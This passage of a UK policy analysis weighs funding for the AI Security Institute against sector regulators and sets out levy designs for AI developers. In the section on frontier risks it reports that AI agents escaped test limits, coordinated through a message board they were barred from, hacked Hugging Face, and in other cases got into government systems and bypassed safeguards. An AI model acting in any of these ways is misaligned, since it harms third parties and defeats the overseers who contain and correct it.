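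AISI may well have contributed indirectly. The claim about human attackers resembles AISI's findings, and MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks by* (2026) links the statement to British tests of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The NCSC could also have passed on AISI's results. But a resemblance is weak evidence, and the regulators did not say where their assessment came from.

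It is less clear how far the ICO and the MHRA draw on AISI. The ICO has done its own research on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The MHRA mainly needs to know whether a diagnostic tool works safely for patients, and testing whether a frontier model can attack a network would not help much with that.

The AI Security Institute has worked on at least one serious present harm. It says it helped shape legislation that allows authorised organisations to test, under strict conditions, whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Such tests would otherwise be legally risky, because creating this material is a crime. Ofcom enforces the online safety rules on the same material, so it should benefit if developers make their models harder to misuse.

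All of these examples concern security or crime, which are within AISI's remit, unlike discrimination. A regulator also needs staff who can understand AISI's results and apply them to its own sector. Ofcom has dozens of AI specialists, but a body with none would struggle to use a technical evaluation. Regulators that are already fairly well resourced can therefore use AISI's help most easily.

AISI's findings can also create work for regulators. After Ofcom warned operators about Mythos, somebody had to check whether they had acted, and a better test next year would probably lead to more letters and more checks. If the two kinds of body are complements, as Narayan says, expanding AISI makes it more worthwhile to expand regulators. He has not drawn that conclusion in public, but it follows fairly directly from his argument.

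### Frontier risks and present harms after 2026

The original dispute was based on the assumption that frontier risks lay in the future and regulators dealt with the present. This became harder to defend in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to use. Onwurah described the incident in a September letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked him what companies had to report after such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

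There have been other such incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, and that this had damaged public trust.

These incidents help AISI's defenders. Campaigners complained before the Bletchley Park summit that the government was too interested in remote and speculative dangers. When an AI system escapes its developer's control and breaks into a real company, one of those dangers has occurred on a small scale. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the most extreme forecasts, because hacking a company is very far from causing human extinction.

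Incidents in which an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system also support the case for stronger regulators. They raise ordinary questions about who is responsible, whether the attacker reached personal data, and whether the victim can get compensation. If an incident exposed a British company's customer records, the ICO would be the natural body to investigate. AISI could help explain how the agent escaped, but it could not make the developer report the incident or pay for the damage.

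The same is true of the agents that ordinary people are starting to use. An assistant that can read a person's email and spend their money raises questions about security, privacy and consumer protection. Ofcom found that most uses of agents in its sectors were still prototypes. It and the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum spent much of 2025-26 studying agents together, and the ICO has published four scenarios for how people might adopt them over the next two to five years. The ICO identifies better ways to evaluate agents as one of the opportunities, which is very close to AISI's work. The two might eventually test the same assistant, with AISI checking whether it can escape control and the ICO checking what it does with people's data.

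The old distinction still works reasonably well for discrimination. A hiring tool can be biased without using a frontier model, and police facial recognition raised legal problems years before ChatGPT. But even here the distinction is partly a political choice. Birtwistle explained that bias in a large general-purpose model can spread to all the products other companies build on it, and that those companies often cannot check for it themselves. AISI could test for this bias before release, but the government decided in 2025 that it would not focus on it.

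Ministers' emphasis has changed. In February 2026, just back from an AI summit in India, Narayan welcomed a shift from "abstract, very long-term questions" to people's everyday experience, and called the Bletchley Park discussions insular and elitist. By October he was talking about crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and the Treasury announced AISI's extra £120 million less than two weeks later. His February remarks sounded rather like the critics of 2023, but funding did not shift to match them.

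### Who wants regulators to have more, and who wants AISI to have less?

Almost all of the named critics have argued that regulators need more money without arguing that AISI should get less, which is a separate claim. Several wanted AISI to do more.

| Critic | Position on regulators | Position on the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace Institute | More money and stronger powers | Regretted that it had dropped bias |
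| Baroness Falkner, then chair of the EHRC | More money for several regulators | Welcomed the government's interest in safe AI |
| Albert Sanchez-Graells, law professor | Adequate money before industrial policy and research | Objected to spending at regulators' expense |
| Lords communications committee, 2024 | Proper resources and powers | Wanted it to take on more, including societal harms |
| Commons science committee, 2024 | More money | Wanted it to keep hiring and get better access |
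| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | A new AI regulator | Credited the government with progress on security risks |

Sanchez-Graells comes closest to the second claim, but he accepted that such spending could be worthwhile. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that the Lords committee wanted the government to "rebalance" its approach. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety* emphasises the peers' worry that catastrophic risks were diverting attention from immediate ones, which is a complaint about AISI's subject more than its budget.

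According to Tech Monitor, the Commons committee broadly supported the government's approach of leaving AI to regulators in each sector. It wanted the government to fund that approach properly, which is a different aim from taking money away from safety testing.

Anyone who wants to cut AISI's budget needs to show that its least useful spending achieves less than the same money would at a regulator, and that a regulator would actually get the money. Pointing out that the EHRC is poor isn't enough. The best candidate for cuts is probably work that other bodies could do. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against AISI becoming a research funder, and it already helps run an £8.5 million grants programme. But they also want AISI to protect its technical staff from overstretch, and would probably prefer that it spend any savings on its own work.

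It is easier to argue that regulators should have shared in the October increase of £120 million. Making up the EHRC's loss to inflation for three years would have taken about £27.6 million, or 23% of the increase, and left AISI £92.4 million on top of its existing plans. Ministers would have had to provide the EHRC's share as day-to-day money from the start.

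## Who should pay for AI regulation, and what has been proposed?

AI developers should probably pay most of the cost of regulating advanced models, much as banks and broadcasters already pay for their regulators. General taxation is a better source for the EHRC, whose work is not tied to any one industry. A levy that raised £20 million a year might cost developers around 0.5% of their UK revenue from AI, though that figure depends on guesses about the market. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees asked for much stronger regulation of AI, but the summaries of their reports contain no cost estimates or funding source. The plans the Prime Minister announced at the end of November include no levy, AI bill or new regulator.

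### Larger grants

The quickest option is to give regulators more public money, because this needs no new law. Parliament approves changes to the current year's budgets every February, so ministers could raise the EHRC's grant within months. Replacing the roughly £9.2 million a year that the EHRC has lost to inflation would take less than 2% of the £500 million that the government says the 2026 Budget put into AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services.

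A regulator funded by a grant depends on the minister who sets it, as the EHRC's long freeze shows. Short-term funding also makes it hard to build a technical team. A regulator that gets £1 million for one year can commission a study or train its lawyers, but it will struggle to attract an experienced engineer to a job that may end the following March. A promise of £1 million a year for five years would be much more useful.

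It may also be unfair for taxpayers to fund additional inspections if AI companies create the need for them and profit from the products. This is a reasonable argument for eventually charging the companies, but a weak one for leaving regulators short of staff in the meantime.

### A shared pool of technical staff

Regulators could also share a pool of specialists. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came fairly close to this idea in 2024, when it asked for "speedier resourcing" of the government's central support teams for regulators, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* by techUK, a technology trade association. A shared pool would go further by lending staff to the regulators themselves.

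£10 million a year would employ 100 specialists at £100,000 each, including overheads. Dividing them equally among the 14 regulators that ministers asked for AI plans would give each about seven. That might be more than some regulators need in a quiet year and too few for the ICO during a large investigation.

Suppose the EHRC wanted three data scientists for six months to examine a company's recruitment software. Borrowing them would cost £150,000, while employing them permanently would cost £300,000 a year, nearly 2% of the EHRC's grant, and they might have little to do between cases.

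The main drawback is that regulators would have to queue for shared staff. A chatbot scandal could occupy most of the pool just when the MHRA needed help with a diagnostic tool. Borrowed staff would also know less about medicine or employment law than permanent staff, and they would need to follow each regulator's rules on confidential evidence.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI, a possible home for the pool, with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do, and safety non-profits around the world already use its evaluation tools. But hosting the pool could endanger AISI's access to models, which depends on developers' goodwill. If its engineers tested a model in March and helped the ICO fine the developer in September, the company would have good reason to refuse AISI early access the next time. A separate unit, perhaps under the Digital Regulation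 Cooperation Forum, would avoid most of this problem and could still use AISI's published tools.

### Proposals for a new regulator

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to their risk, and impose strong sanctions on organisations that damage human rights. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

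The committee's summary does not discuss who should fund the regulator. The committee comes closest when it complains that large developers can pass legal liability on to their customers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. It thinks responsibility for preventing harm should lie with whoever is best able to prevent it. This argument is about liability, but it also supports charging developers rather than, say, every employer that buys a recruitment tool.

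The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November focused on frontier AI. Its summary proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would need an enforcer, but does not call for a new regulator. AISI would be an awkward choice for the same reason that it would be an awkward host for a pool of investigators. The MPs also proposed a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety.

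The MPs said that Britain must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier of AI. They gave no figure for this in their summary, and the ten gaps they identified would cost very different amounts to fill. Compulsory incident reporting mostly requires companies to write reports and a small team of officials to read them. Independent verification of safety claims is much more expensive, because somebody has to repeat the tests. Better liability rules would make companies bear some of the cost of harm without going through a regulator's budget, though victims would still have to pay for a lawyer.

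AI bodies abroad give a very rough idea of what a new regulator might cost. Canada planned to spend C$5.1 million, about £3 million, on its AI commissioner in one year. A British body with 140 staff, as many as the EU's AI Office, would cost £14 million a year at £100,000 per person, excluding computing. Enforcing the human rights committee's rules in every workplace and public service could cost far more. The ICO, whose remit is similarly broad, collects about £121 million a year in fees.

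A new regulator could also save money elsewhere. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, argues that a single regulator for model design would reduce the need for overlapping rules from several regulators. For example, frontier companies have the expertise to make their models resist "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), so asking them once is likely to be cheaper than asking the thousands of businesses that use their models. The argument is weaker for harms that depend on the setting, such as an employer using an otherwise sound model to dismiss staff unfairly.

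Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who served in the government that designed the current approach, opposes a single AI regulator. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that existing regulators should adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. This would avoid the cost of setting up another organisation and make use of regulators that already know their sectors. However, the poorest regulators would still lack technical staff unless they received more money.

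Recruitment is another problem for a new body. If it hired 50 specialists from the regulators that the Lords surveyed in 2024, it would take more than a fifth of their roughly 230. Even if the new body were well funded, the ICO and Ofcom could become less able to deal with AI. Hiring from companies would avoid this, but would probably mean paying higher salaries.

### The government's response and the AISI letter

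Ministers have been cautious about new regulation. In April 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that the government still wanted the vast majority of AI systems regulated at the point of use. He was a little more open by September, when he told Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond to AI and "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Those interventions could include a levy or a regulator, but his statement doesn't commit the government to either.

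Narayan wrote that letter on 23 September, nine days after the human rights committee's report and eight weeks before the business committee's, so it is not a formal reply to either. The government's reply to the first report was due by 14 November. By the usual two-month convention, the government has until January 2027 to reply to the second.

AISI's directors added to the pressure at the end of November by warning about the pace of AI development in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there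 was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The newspaper quotes no request for more money or for a regulator, but the warning could support either. If safety techniques are inadequate, AISI has more to test and research, but somebody may also need the power to stop a company from using or releasing a system that fails the tests, which more testing money alone would not provide.

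Burnham made the letter public on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to agree on, including openness from developers about risks, quick reporting of incidents, and checks by independent experts. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

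Each of these guardrails needs staff, and the statement does not specify who would pay for the checks. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluations. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards. Some of AISI's extra £120 million may therefore go on diplomacy and foreign requests rather than more tests for Britain.

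The £500 million that Burnham cited from the Budget probably overlaps heavily with the £455 million of security measures announced in October, so the two should not be added together. In describing what the money covers, he mentioned frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but not the EHRC, the ICO or any other existing regulator.

### How a levy could work

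In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had found the £10 million for regulators insufficient, suggested that the next government consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry to supplement or replace public funding for regulators' work on AI. A one-off levy would suit training, equipment or the development of new tests, but regulators would need a recurring levy to pay for permanent investigators, or they would have to dismiss them when the money ran out.

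Suppose the government wanted to raise £20 million a year. This would pay for ten specialists at each of 14 regulators, at £100,000 per person, with £6 million left for computing, legal advice and collecting the levy. Suppose also that 20 developers earn a total of £4 billion a year from AI in the UK:

- Four large developers earn £800 million each.
- Six medium-sized developers earn £100 million each.
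- Ten small developers earn £20 million each.

These revenues are invented, and so is the number of firms. The yearly charge per firm would depend heavily on how the government designed the levy:

| Design | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same charge for every firm | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| 0.5% of UK AI revenue | £4 million | £0.5 million | £0.1 million |
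| 0.53% of revenue, with firms under £50 million exempt | £4.2 million | £0.53 million | Nothing |
| 0.61% of revenue above £50 million | £4.5 million | £0.3 million | Nothing |

The equal charge is clearly the worst design, since it takes 5% of a small developer's revenue and only 0.125% of a large one's. The fourth is probably the best, because a firm's bill would start at nothing when its revenue crossed £50 million and rise gradually from there. Under the third, the same firm would suddenly owe about £263,000, which would give it a reason to stay just below the threshold.

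The rate depends on the assumed revenue, so if developers earned only £2 billion in the UK, the simple 0.5% charge would have to be 1%. Revenue from AI would also be difficult to measure. A company that sells a chatbot subscription knows what it earns from AI, but one that adds an AI assistant to its office software could argue that customers were paying for the rest of the software. The government could instead charge according to total UK turnover or the number of users, which are easier to measure but less closely connected to the risks.

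Another option would be to raise the data protection fees that organisations already pay to the ICO. Raising an extra £20 million would increase fees by about 17%, or roughly £8 a year for a small business that now pays around £50. The money would be easy to collect, but businesses with little connection to AI, such as a plumber who keeps a list of customers, would also pay for its regulation. Ministers would probably also need to change the law before giving any of the money to the EHRC.

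New York may soon provide a more direct precedent. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers. The department already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and the amended act appears to extend this arrangement to large AI developers, who would share the office's operating costs. If so, the companies that create the office's work would fund it, and small developers would be exempt.

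In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could provide a starting point. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would let cyber security regulators recover their costs from the firms they oversee. It is unclear whether this would cover AI developers if Parliament also accepts the later clause on inspecting them.

A levy would not automatically let regulators spend more, as the Treasury's long-standing cap on Ofcom shows. If ministers introduced a £20 million levy and cut regulators' grants by £20 million, taxpayers would save money and regulators would be no better off. The government would have to raise spending limits at the same time, and decide in advance how much would go to bodies such as the EHRC that cannot charge an industry themselves.

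### Objections to a levy

Some people worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it. In the example above, four developers would pay at least 80% of the levy under every design except the equal charge. If one of them left the UK, the others would have to pay more or the regulators would lose at least a fifth of the money. That gives each large developer some influence, especially over a government anxious to attract investment.

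Experience in other sectors suggests that regulators can still penalise the companies that fund them. Banks pay for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regularly fines them. BT pays charges to Ofcom, which fined it £17.5 million in 2024 over a failure of the emergency call service. These fees are compulsory, so a company cannot withhold them because it dislikes an investigation. Setting the levy for several years at a time would further protect the regulator's independence.

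An AI regulator funded by compulsory levies and with a legal right of access could be more independent of developers than AISI. Taxpayers fund AISI, but it still needs companies' permission to test their models. Neither levies nor grants prevent other kinds of influence, such as officials hoping for a well-paid job at the company they are investigating.

Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If a developer passed on the whole of a 0.5% charge, a £20 monthly subscription would rise by 10p, which seems unlikely to put many people off using AI. It is also reasonable for users to pay part of the cost of making a product safe, particularly when the alternative is to charge taxpayers who may not use it.

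The levy is in some tension with the government's hopes for growth, but in this example it would raise only £20 million a year. The business committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, nearly 2,000 times as much. The committee also argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. If better-funded regulators increased that trust, developers would recover some of the levy through extra sales. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that £20 million of regulation would have that effect.

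An AI levy could protect small firms by using thresholds similar to those in existing regulatory charges. The ICO's fees rise with an organisation's size, and Ofcom's online safety fees apply only to companies with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue, with an exemption for those that earn less than £10 million in the UK. Small developers would still have to pay to comply with the rules, which might well cost more than a levy of a few thousand pounds.

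A levy on revenue would be harder to apply to open-weight models. The committee points out that the most advanced models come mostly from developers in the United States and China, and that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A British company could run such a model on its own computers without paying the developer, so the levy would raise nothing from that use. Charging the cloud companies that host these models would recover some of the money, but would miss anyone using their own machines.

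A levy on the biggest developers would also fall mainly on American companies. The United States has objected for years to Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2% of the UK revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. A 0.5% charge that paid only for regulation would be easier to defend than a general tax, but the US government might still object to it.
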